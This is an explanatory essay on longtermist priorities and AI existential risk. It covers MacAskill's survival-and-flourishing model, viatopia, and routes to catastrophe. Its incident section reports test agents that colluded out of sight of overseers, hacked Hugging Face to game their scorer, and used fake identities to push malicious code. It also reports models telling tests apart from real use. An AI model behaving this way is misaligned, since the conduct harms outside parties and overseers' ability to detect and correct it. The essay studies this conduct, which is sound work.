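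Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, turns this into a formula. Let *S* be the probability of surviving this century. Let *F* be the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future, meaning one that only one future in ten thousand would surpass. The expected value of the future has two parts:

*S* × (value if humanity survives) + (1 − *S*) × (value if it does not)

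The supplement counts extinction as zero and every other failure to survive as approximately zero, so the second part disappears. It also assumes that nobody today can change the chance of surviving in later centuries, so that chance affects all options equally and drops out of the comparison, leaving *S* × *F*.

MacAskill illustrates the formula with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, figures close to his own estimates. The expected value is 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

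The ratio between the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) ÷ [(1 − *S*)*F*]. With MacAskill's numbers, the odds of surviving are 4 to 1 and the shortfall in flourishing is nine times what humanity achieves, so the ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. Because the two factors multiply, the ratio is very sensitive to the inputs, as the range of estimates in the supplement shows.

| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
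|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Nobody can solve either problem completely, so the ratio measures how much is at stake rather than what people should work on. The difference is less dramatic for smaller changes. With survival at 80 per cent and flourishing at 10 per cent, one extra percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one extra point of survival. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of not surviving.

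Forethought adds that the worlds most in need of saving may have less valuable futures, even if they are saved. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and its future is worth 19 per cent of the best possible future. The badly run world has a 38 per cent risk, and its future is worth 1 per cent. On average, the risk is 20 per cent and the value is 10 per cent, as in MacAskill's example. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that was about to happen, there is a 95 per cent chance that they did so in the badly run world (odds of 38 to 2). The expected value of the saved future is therefore 1.9 per cent (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19), about a fifth of the average.

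A low score doesn't mean life is bad. A future worth a hundredth of the best feasible one could still be far happier than the world today, and everyone in it might be glad to be alive.

The model also defines catastrophe narrowly. Humanity fails to survive only if something locks it into a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a permanent future worth 5 per cent of the best counts as survival. Bostrom might well call that same future a flawed realization, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. People who disagree about whether avoiding existential catastrophe is enough may therefore partly disagree about what counts as one. But even if the term covered every future worth less than 10 per cent of the best, a future worth 30 per cent would be neither an existential catastrophe nor a utopia.

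### Why a utopia may be a narrow target

MacAskill's estimate of 10 per cent depends on the claim that most futures that look good fall far short of the best ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future, and a "eutopia" as one with at least nine tenths. They argue that few possible futures are even mostly great.

Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or other great wrongs, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Even a rich and peaceful future society could likewise make mistakes that its members fail to notice.

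The treatment of digital minds is one example. If people own such minds and use them as they please, the minds may suffer, or may have much worse lives than they could have had. Giving them full voting rights could also go badly if they multiply faster than humans, take control of society and discard something valuable about human life. Adopting the wrong theory of wellbeing could be a similar mistake. A civilization that cares only about pleasure might fill the universe with blissful machines that have no friendships and learn nothing. If friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, that civilization would lose nearly all the value it could have created. A civilization of friends and scholars would suffer the same loss if only pleasure matters.

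None of these mistakes requires extinction, only some involve suffering, and some might not even make anybody unhappy. Being cautious does not help either, because a choice that is cautious under one moral theory can be disastrous under another. For example, leaving most of the universe as a nature reserve would satisfy some environmentalists, but would forgo nearly all the possible value on any view in which the goal is to have as many flourishing lives as possible.

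Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to show how a single failing could ruin an otherwise excellent future. In their toy model, each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is a half, but the expected value of the product is only 1/32, or about 3 per cent of the maximum. Three futures in four are worth less than 3.4 per cent, and only about one in a thousand is worth more than 48 per cent. They compare a future with a single failing to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression, which may leave them little better off than most people.

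The size of a civilization also matters. According to the simplest theories, value is proportional to the resources people put to good use, so twice as many flourishing planets are twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could eventually reach 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, and a common-sense utopia confined to the solar system would achieve far less. Even a civilization that used all those galaxies could fall short, because the best uses of matter and energy may be many times better than ordinary good ones.

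### Views on which value has a ceiling

Many people will take that conclusion as a reason to reject the theory. They may think that value has a ceiling, and that once enough people are flourishing, each additional person adds less and less value. A common-sense utopia might then come close to the best possible future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most such views are demanding in another way. Suppose that good things can add at most 1 to a future's value and bad things can subtract at most 1. Suppose also that a common-sense utopia around one star adds 0.5, and a star system full of bad things subtracts 0.5. Now imagine that civilization spreads to all 10²² stars they think it could reach, and just one part in 10²² of it goes badly. The good things add nearly 1, but the bad things fill a whole star system and subtract 0.5. The total is below 0.5, so the future isn't even mostly great.

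This result is close to the moral premise of the dependence argument, but it doesn't appeal to guilt or injustice. If the value of happiness has an upper limit and suffering doesn't count against that same limit, then a tiny suffering minority can disqualify a vast civilization as a utopia, and even one suffering being in ten billion would be far too many.

The calculation assumes that good and bad things are scored separately before the scores are combined. Someone could instead subtract the bad from the good and apply the ceiling to what is left. The suffering of a tiny minority would then hardly matter, and a wide range of futures would count as utopian after all. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit this, but point to a strange consequence. If happy galaxies exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, the universe would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would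 make it a mostly great one.

That result is strange, but so are some consequences of the theory that value is proportional to resources. On that theory, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach their conclusion by eliminating the alternatives, and a reader who finds this gamble more absurd than the problem with the million galaxies could reject the theory that implies it instead. Their argument shows that utopia is a narrow target on many moral theories, but not that people who are content with a common-sense utopia are making a mistake.

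### Other reasons for doubt

Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion isn't intuitive. If many wonderful futures have less than half the value of the best one, we should hope for a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction over a guarantee of one of those futures. They add that hoping for a gamble doesn't entitle anyone to take it, since it may be very wrong to risk other people's lives for a better outcome. They also suggest a reason to distrust the intuition against their conclusion. People tend to imagine that their lives would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, then want something more once they get it, and they may be making the same mistake about civilization.

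Uncertainty about ethics could widen the range of futures that count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides their belief equally among three theories. A common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on the two theories that have a ceiling on value and 0.0001 on the third, which has no ceiling. The average is 0.53, just enough for a mostly great future. But taking this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that assumption arbitrary, and the methods they find more plausible give more weight to the theory without a ceiling. They draw no firm conclusion because different ways of comparing the theories lead to different choices.

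The toy model makes the simplifying assumption that the factors are largely independent. With five independent scores, fewer than one future in a thousand reaches half of the maximum. If a society that was wise about one question was equally wise about all the others, a single random score would apply to all five factors, and about one future in eight would reach half of the maximum. The real correlation between the factors presumably lies between these extremes, but nobody knows where.

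People might also deliberately aim for a good future. The argument for a narrow target covers only how futures would turn out without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones. Future people could come to agree on what is valuable, or they could disagree and trade, with those who want solitude taking distant galaxies and those who want company staying close to home. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such possibilities in the next essay of the series and still find a near-best future unlikely.

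The most practical objection is that work on flourishing may achieve very little, which Forethought considers the most likely way the case for it fails. Almost everyone wants to stay alive, so warnings about extinction can appeal to a desire people already have. Far fewer people care how a distant civilization uses other galaxies, and some may resist changes that go against their interests, such as rights for AI systems. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for settling space would probably require international agreement. Much of the work might also come too late, since new fields of research take years to develop. For these reasons, MacAskill claims only that flourishing deserves roughly as much priority as survival, despite the factor of 36.

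### Futures worth less than nothing

In the surviving-and-flourishing model, the worst futures count as ones in which humanity survives. This is because "not surviving" means ending up with a value close to zero, and a universe of torture has a value far below zero. Such futures therefore lower the average value of the futures in which humanity survives. Forethought accordingly places suffering risks under flourishing and says they might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how much anyone can do about them.

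The average value of surviving futures can hide terrible ones. If every surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the best, the average is 10 per cent. The average is the same if 95 per cent of surviving futures are worth 20 per cent each and the other 5 per cent are worth −180 per cent (0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 180 = 10), so the two cases are equal in the model. But in the second case, replacing the terrible futures with empty ones would raise the average to 19 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, that would be a gain of 7.2 points, compared with 2 points from making survival certain.

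The supplement also assumes that the average is positive. If it were negative, helping humanity to survive would make the expected future worse. Whether the assumption is safe depends on how bad the worst futures can get. In one theory that Moorhouse and MacAskill use as an illustration, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. A one-in-100,000 chance of the worst future would then lower the average by 0.1, enough to cancel all the value in MacAskill's estimate of 10 per cent.

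MacAskill's own view is less alarming. In a footnote to the collected edition, he writes that he expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and that suffering risks are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that trying to make good futures better is usually the higher priority, though he is "far from certain". The model doesn't support that judgment, because it doesn't separate the probability of a terrible future from the quality of a good one.

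### Viatopia

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, aiming directly for it is risky. MacAskill's alternative is "viatopia", a state from which society can reach a very good future without deciding in advance what that future is. In the 2025 series, he suggests that such a society would have very little existential risk, let many moral outlooks flourish, and keep many possible futures open while making major decisions thoughtfully.

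MacAskill develops the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026). He compares it to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career, and to lost hikers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and tries to build it. Past generations were confident in many ideals that now look appalling. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks protopianism can't guide people when many huge problems arrive at once, or help them decide whether to speed AI up for new medicines or slow it down for safety.

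MacAskill adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to describe what a viatopia would need. Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought, and MacAskill looks for the equivalent for whole societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society steer well, such as keeping options open, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. One form a viatopia could take is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed earlier. It is a period of safety in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

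His definition became more demanding between the two texts. In 2025 he defined a viatopia as a state in which society *can* guide itself to a near-best future, and by 2026 as a state that is "on track" for one. A society with wealth, knowledge and free debate could easily satisfy the first definition but not the second, because it might still choose badly.

Some items on the list also conflict. MacAskill wants to keep a wide range of futures possible, but that range could include terrible ones unless society rules them out. He wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn viatopian institutions, but stable institutions can also preserve their founders' mistakes. Abundance and advanced technology are useful for almost any purpose, including cruel ones. The list includes a low risk of catastrophe but doesn't mention severe suffering, so a society could achieve everything on the list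 and still rely on suffering digital workers while it deliberated. A suffering-focused reader would want to add protection for any being that might be able to feel, and would want it in place before the deliberation starts.

MacAskill returned to the series in April 2026 with *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026), which reposted the full text of the supplement for a week of discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Other writing from 2026 raises the question of whether there will be time for a viatopia. In June, Amodei (2026) observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation can take several years, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". He wrote that he and other safety advocates had mostly sought measures that preserve options or better inform the public, and that these are not enough. If he is right about the pace, companies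 and governments may settle some of the questions that a viatopia should leave open, before anyone has built the institutions for thinking them through.

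## How could AI end humanity or permanently destroy its potential?

There are at least five routes by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A misaligned AI could take over. People could use AI to kill enormous numbers of people. Humans could gradually lose their influence without any attack. A small group could use AI to make its rule permanent. Machines that feel nothing could replace all beings that can feel. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie, predicts that most real dangers will combine several causes. Still, a good reason to doubt one route may not apply to the others.

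In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki treat each route to existential catastrophe as a chain of events and ask for separate evidence for every step. Serious harm caused by an AI is only the first step. The harm must also spread, people must fail to stop it, and any survivors must fail to recover. If a necessary step doesn't happen, the result falls short of an existential catastrophe, though millions of people might still die.

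### Takeover by misaligned AI

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A takeover by such agents would require roughly the following chain of events.

1. Companies build agents that plan and act better than people in most fields.
2. Training leaves at least one agent with goals that its makers did not intend.
3. Those goals give it a reason to gain power or resist correction.
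4. Its makers fail to notice this, or notice too late to stop it.
5. It becomes more powerful than all the people and other AI systems that oppose it.
6. It kills everyone, or permanently excludes people from decisions about the future.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes several ways an AI could end up with unintended goals. Its makers might specify the goal badly. If a company rewards an AI for reducing reported accidents, the AI can prevent accidents or discourage people from reporting them. Even with a perfect specification, the AI might learn a different goal that happens to produce the right behavior in training. A security system trained on a network where every unfamiliar user was an intruder might learn to block unfamiliar users, and then lock out new employees. An AI might also seize control of the process that rewards it, and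 would then have a reason to keep that control.

Staying switched on and acquiring money or computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might seek them even if nobody asked it to. Bengio and colleagues think this is likely whatever goal the AI starts with. The Sienickis say it depends on the system and its constraints. Their claim is easier to defend, because an agent that does one small job and then stops has little to gain from resisting shutdown. But a takeover would require only one sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong kind of goal, and companies are trying to build agents that pursue large goals over long periods.

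Competition could make it harder to catch a misaligned AI in time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that in a race between the United States and China, each country risks losing to the other, going to war, or losing human control over AI. A government that fears defeat has a reason to cut short the safety work that might reveal a misaligned system.

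Becoming more powerful than everyone else is probably the most demanding step. AI systems can copy themselves, so they could eventually outnumber people as well as outthink them. But they run on chips in data centers, and people currently build the chips, repair the data centers and supply the electricity. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. It would first need robots that could maintain an industrial economy, or human helpers who did not understand what they were helping with.

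In Bostrom's classification, an AI that killed everyone would cause human extinction, or a flawed realization if it went on to build an advanced civilization with little of value in it. The outcome would also be a flawed realization if people survived without power in such a civilization. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth after human extinction, and such a species might not care about anything that we value. After a takeover, it would also have to contend with the AI, as would any human survivors. People living under a tyrant can wait for the tyrant to die, but an AI need not die, and its goals could become locked in.

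### What AI agents did in 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 provide evidence about the middle of this chain. In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Redwood Research counted more than 70,000 messages and files and found that about 700 agents joined the attack.

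In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, traces the message board to an agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately. More than fifty other agents joined within hours. They worked together on ways to cheat, and some gave up their own chance of success to collect information for the rest. The most common reason they gave for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure the agents could share. The main model involved was one OpenAI had kept for internal use.

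The incident supports the claims about unintended goals and late detection. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve problems, but many pursued a high score instead, and they acquired resources and attacked an outside company to get it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to do well on a test, which is very different from seeking lasting control over people, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the extent of the security breach, so their findings cannot show how far a more ambitious group of agents could have gone.

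The second incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them across 9 of its 43 runs, though most were part of one sustained effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its acceptance. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

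The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to succeed as intended. None of them tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, which one might expect of an AI trying to escape human control.

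*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations to examine whether the model could be excused because it thought its victims were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. In its own analysis of such incidents, Anthropic found two recurring faults: Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

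XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. The cause matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test and may still be dangerous. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had warned in February that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

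The Sienickis describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

*G*(*t*) = *C*ₐᵢ(*t*) − *C*꜀ₒₙₜᵣₒₗ(*t*)

The first quantity stands for the consequential capabilities of AI at time *t*, and the second for people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt AI. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the formula is only shorthand. Control may still be adequate as the gap widens if the safeguards started with a large margin, and a gap that stays the same can already be unsafe. The incidents show that the safeguards in two settings were too weak for the agents there, but not how large the gap is elsewhere.

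### Catastrophic misuse

An AI can also contribute to a catastrophe by doing what its user wants. Suppose a group wants to kill as many people as possible. AI would have to give them expertise they lacked, and they would have to turn it into a working weapon. The weapon's effects would then have to spread around the world faster than people could respond, and leave either no survivors or too few to rebuild.

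Bostrom worries about inventions that would put immense destructive power into many hands. In a large enough population, somebody will use it. Nuclear weapons could have been such an invention, but they require a rare material that is expensive to make. The next discovery might not have a similar obstacle, and AI could speed up discoveries and reduce the skill needed to exploit them.

The evidence mostly concerns whether AI can supply expertise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a good reason for caution, but the tests did not show that the models would provide such help. A novice with excellent advice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The evidence that people are willing to misuse AI is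 stronger, since criminals and groups linked to governments already use it in cyberattacks. Those attacks can do great damage without coming close to threatening humanity's survival.

The gap between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe is especially wide for weapons. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population. Killing that many people would leave more than seven billion alive. To cause extinction, a weapon would have to reach people on remote islands and in isolated settlements, or leave all survivors unable to have children.

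If some people survived, the disaster would be existential only if civilization never recovered. Bostrom calls this unrecovered collapse and classifies it as a form of permanent stagnation. He suggests that we might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts otherwise has to explain what would stop them. Grey and Segerie mention an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

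Misuse could also lead to an AI takeover. Bengio and colleagues point out that some people would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity, and might deliberately release an AI designed to preserve itself. That person would not need a weapon that could reach everyone, because the AI could keep pursuing its goals long after they had died or changed their mind.

### Gradual disempowerment

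People could lose control of the future even if no AI ever disobeyed them. The Sienickis describe a version of this in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, their own influence weakens, and they lose any realistic way to restore it.

Each step toward dependence on AI could seem sensible at the time. Suppose a city lets an AI run its power grid because the AI prevents more blackouts than the engineers did. In the first year, the engineers could take over again within a day. Thirty years later, they have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the AI has redesigned the grid so that no human team could operate it. The council can still legally switch off the AI, but doing so would leave the city without electricity.

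Similarly, companies, armies and governments that rely on slow human decisions may lose to competitors that don't. Ordinary people could also lose their bargaining power. Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which has given citizens some influence even where they had no vote. A government that could get all of this from machines would have less reason to listen to them. Grey and Segerie add that AI-generated content could make it hard to distinguish truth from fiction, so people might not notice what they were losing.

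AI has spread quickly enough to make the first step plausible. In early 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below a tenth. But people can use AI widely and still be able to do without it. When AISI discovered what its agents were doing, it stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. Disempowerment in the relevant sense would be under way only if stopping an AI system had become so disruptive that the people in charge would not consider it.

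The loss could become permanent if people forget how to do what the machines now do. Competition could also make it permanent, because a country that took decisions back from AI might become poorer or more vulnerable than its rivals. All the major powers might then want to reverse course, but none would dare to go first. A treaty could break that deadlock if governments still had enough influence over their own institutions to carry it out.

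Whether a permanent loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on one's values. The Sienickis count it as one even if people remain prosperous. Bostrom's definition depends instead on how much good humanity's descendants achieve. Under that definition, the outcome would be a flawed realization if the AI systems in charge wasted most of the available resources, and permanent stagnation if they kept civilization at roughly its present level forever. If they created a magnificent future in which people were happy but had no say, someone who values self-government mainly for its results might call it a success, while someone who thinks a good life includes shaping one's own society would not. Grey and Segerie describe a related fear that people could be safe and comfortable but have no sense of purpose.

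### Permanent rule by a small group

A small group could use AI to rule forever only if the AI obeyed the group. Work that makes AI systems more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of permanent rule by a small group.

The group might be the leaders of a government, an army or an AI company. They would need to control the most capable AI systems and have a large enough lead to overcome their rivals. They would also have to extend their rule to the whole world, since a dictatorship in one country would leave the rest of humanity free to build something better. And their rule would have to survive every later rebellion, mistake and change of leader.

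AI could remove some of the usual limits on tyranny. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler who replaced them with machines that reliably followed orders would need far fewer willing people. Dictators also die, and their successors often change their policies. An AI could keep enforcing a dictator's rules after his death, though nobody yet knows how to build one that would interpret them faithfully for thousands of years.

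Political leaders see AI as a source of national power. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In September 2026, President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

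A group that wanted to dominate the world with superintelligence might not be able to. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless by finding its submarines or building a perfect missile defense. But Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even efforts directed by a superintelligence. Others think that spies would quickly erase any lead. If they are right, a group might dominate its own country but would find it hard to dominate the world.

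A regime that blocked further technology would cause the kind of permanent stagnation that Bostrom calls plateauing. If it let technology mature but used it to preserve narrow or mistaken values, it would cause a flawed realization. This could happen even if the rulers weren't unusually wicked. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to make their moral views permanent, slavery might never have ended. Rulers who enjoyed cruelty could also cause a suffering catastrophe.

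Permanence is the hardest part to establish. Bostrom observes that the longer the period, the more likely it is that something will disrupt a plateau. A regime with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each century would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years, and almost no chance of lasting a million. To last that long, it would have to become more secure as it aged, for instance by eliminating every possible source of opposition. But a regime that eventually fell could still do permanent damage by using up irreplaceable resources or leaving nobody capable of doing better.

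### A rich civilization that nobody experiences

Bostrom's civilization of unconscious machines could arise without violence or tyranny. Machines would first take over most work and decisions. They would then replace biological people, perhaps because people have fewer children, or because many choose to copy their minds onto computers and discard their bodies. This would be a catastrophe only if the machines had no conscious experience and people failed to discover this in time to change course.

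That discovery could be very difficult. A digital copy of a person would presumably report the same feelings as the original, whether or not it had any, because it would have the same memories and habits of speech. Friends of the first volunteers might hear that everything was wonderful and decide to follow them. The mass copying of minds could be the kind of mistake Bostrom warns about. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants, and warns that people might choose one that looked perfect but was badly flawed.

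The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned, cooperated and gave reasons for what they did, but a system might do all of this without feeling anything. A more capable successor could run an economy without anyone knowing whether it felt anything. The size of this danger depends on whether digital minds can be sentient, which is still disputed.

Bostrom puts this kind of flawed realization in a subclass called "unconsummated realization", which also includes milder failures. In these, consciousness might survive but be far less abundant than it could have been, or the universe might contain many minds that are much less happy than they could have been.

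The loss would become permanent once no conscious beings remained with the power to reverse it. Unconscious machines could still pursue goals and repair mistakes, but they would treat the absence of feeling as a mistake only if someone had given them a goal that depended on feeling. They might even have inherited a human theory that implied they were conscious.

### The sceptics' case

Many researchers accept that AI will bring great changes but doubt that each step in these chains would lead to the next. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat AI like a separate species. They compared it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and are "normal" technologies in their sense. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026),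 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly. They mainly dispute the idea that a superintelligence would overcome everything that slows change in the real world.

They also question a common account of how AI would become so powerful, in which AI automates AI research, each generation builds a better successor, and capabilities rise explosively. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When agents tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers.

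This is a reasonable objection to predictions of a sudden explosion, but it is based on the agents of mid-2026, and Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat the test with newer ones. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked. Taking over the world would be about as open-ended as a task could be. An AI could not practice it thousands of times, and its opponents would adapt. The chasm gives more reason to doubt the last steps of a takeover than the first ones. It hardly affects the risk of gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if machines never improved themselves.

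In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue that an AI general enough to take over the world would recognize the absurdity of destroying it to carry out a trivial command. A chess engine can pursue victory single-mindedly because its goal never comes into question in the closed world of the game, but acting well in the open world requires the ability to step back and ask whether a plan still makes sense. In their view, the Hugging Face attack showed the limits of the agents' generality.

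Archer and Suhendra may be right about what today's agents lack, but an agent doesn't have to be wise to be dangerous. Humans have conquered countries in pursuit of foolish aims. Recognizing that people would find a plan absurd or harmful also doesn't give an AI a reason to abandon it. Järviniemi and colleagues observed this on a small scale when Mythos 5 stated that an attack would harm real people and frequently attacked anyway. The ability to revise a plan doesn't guarantee better goals, so to rule out a misaligned superintelligence, Archer and Suhendra would have to show that greater understanding leads to them.

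Sceptics can also discount the incidents because they happened in tests that encouraged hacking. AISI itself urges caution, since it saw only a few events under very specific conditions and found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But the targets were real, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, another of the METR investigators, gives a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people get.

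The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether companies can reliably give AI the right goals. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and several co-authors (2025) agreed that alignment remained unsolved and that safety could not rest on training alone. They also expected AI to keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, which would make it unsuitable for the most critical jobs. AI's unreliability would offer some protection only if companies and governments kept it out of those jobs, and competition gives them a reason to use it before it is reliable.

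The sceptics' main argument is that bottlenecks would slow AI down. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI could design drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. By the same reasoning, even a brilliant AI would have to deal with laws, supply chains and human cooperation before it could remake the world. Some of these obstacles would slow any AI, because factories take time to build. Others, such as the permission a company needs to test a drug, restrain only those who obey the rules, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not ask for permission. People can also choose to remove a bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues want to find ways to make drug testing faster, which may be wise for medicine, but the gradual route to disempowerment consists of many decisions to remove bottlenecks, and some of those would be much less wise.

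Kapoor and colleagues also stress society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb harm and recover, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience is a strong reason to doubt that a cyberattack or an engineered disease would end humanity. It would be less effective against an intelligent opponent that watched the recovery and interfered with it. It also depends on institutions that can recognize when something has gone wrong and still have the power to act, and permanent rule or gradual disempowerment would take those abilities away.

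## How could AI create vast suffering that nobody intends?

AI could cause astronomical suffering that nobody wants, as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. This is called an incidental suffering risk. DiGiovanni thinks the most plausible cases involve agents with astronomical resources who find that one of the most efficient ways to get what they want also causes large-scale suffering.

### How suffering becomes a by-product

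Natural selection is the oldest precedent for vast suffering that nobody intended, although it has no goal in the ordinary sense. Genes spread when they help animals survive and reproduce, and pain helps by making animals avoid injury. Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have arrived at pain because it was the simplest way to guide behavior. An animal's comfort influences natural selection only if it affects reproduction, so animals have suffered from hunger, disease and predators for as long as they have been able to feel.

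Factory farming is a more recent precedent. Few farmers or customers want the animals to suffer, but people want cheap meat, and crowding animals together makes it cheaper. By DiGiovanni's figures, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 it was killing about 70 billion a year, roughly nine for every person alive.

DiGiovanni makes the same point about slaveholders, who inflicted some suffering on purpose, as punishment, but allowed much more because they gave their victims so little moral consideration. Technology increased the scale of the suffering. Sotala and Gloor note that advances in seafaring made possible the transatlantic slave trade, in which traders shipped close to 12 million Africans.

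Some simple algebra shows why a larger operation need not be a more careful one. Suppose a company plans to build *N* digital workers. Each would suffer an amount *s*, and a painless version would cost *c* more per worker. Let *w* be what the company would pay to prevent one unit of suffering. It will choose the painless version only if

*N* × *w* × *s* > *N* × *c*

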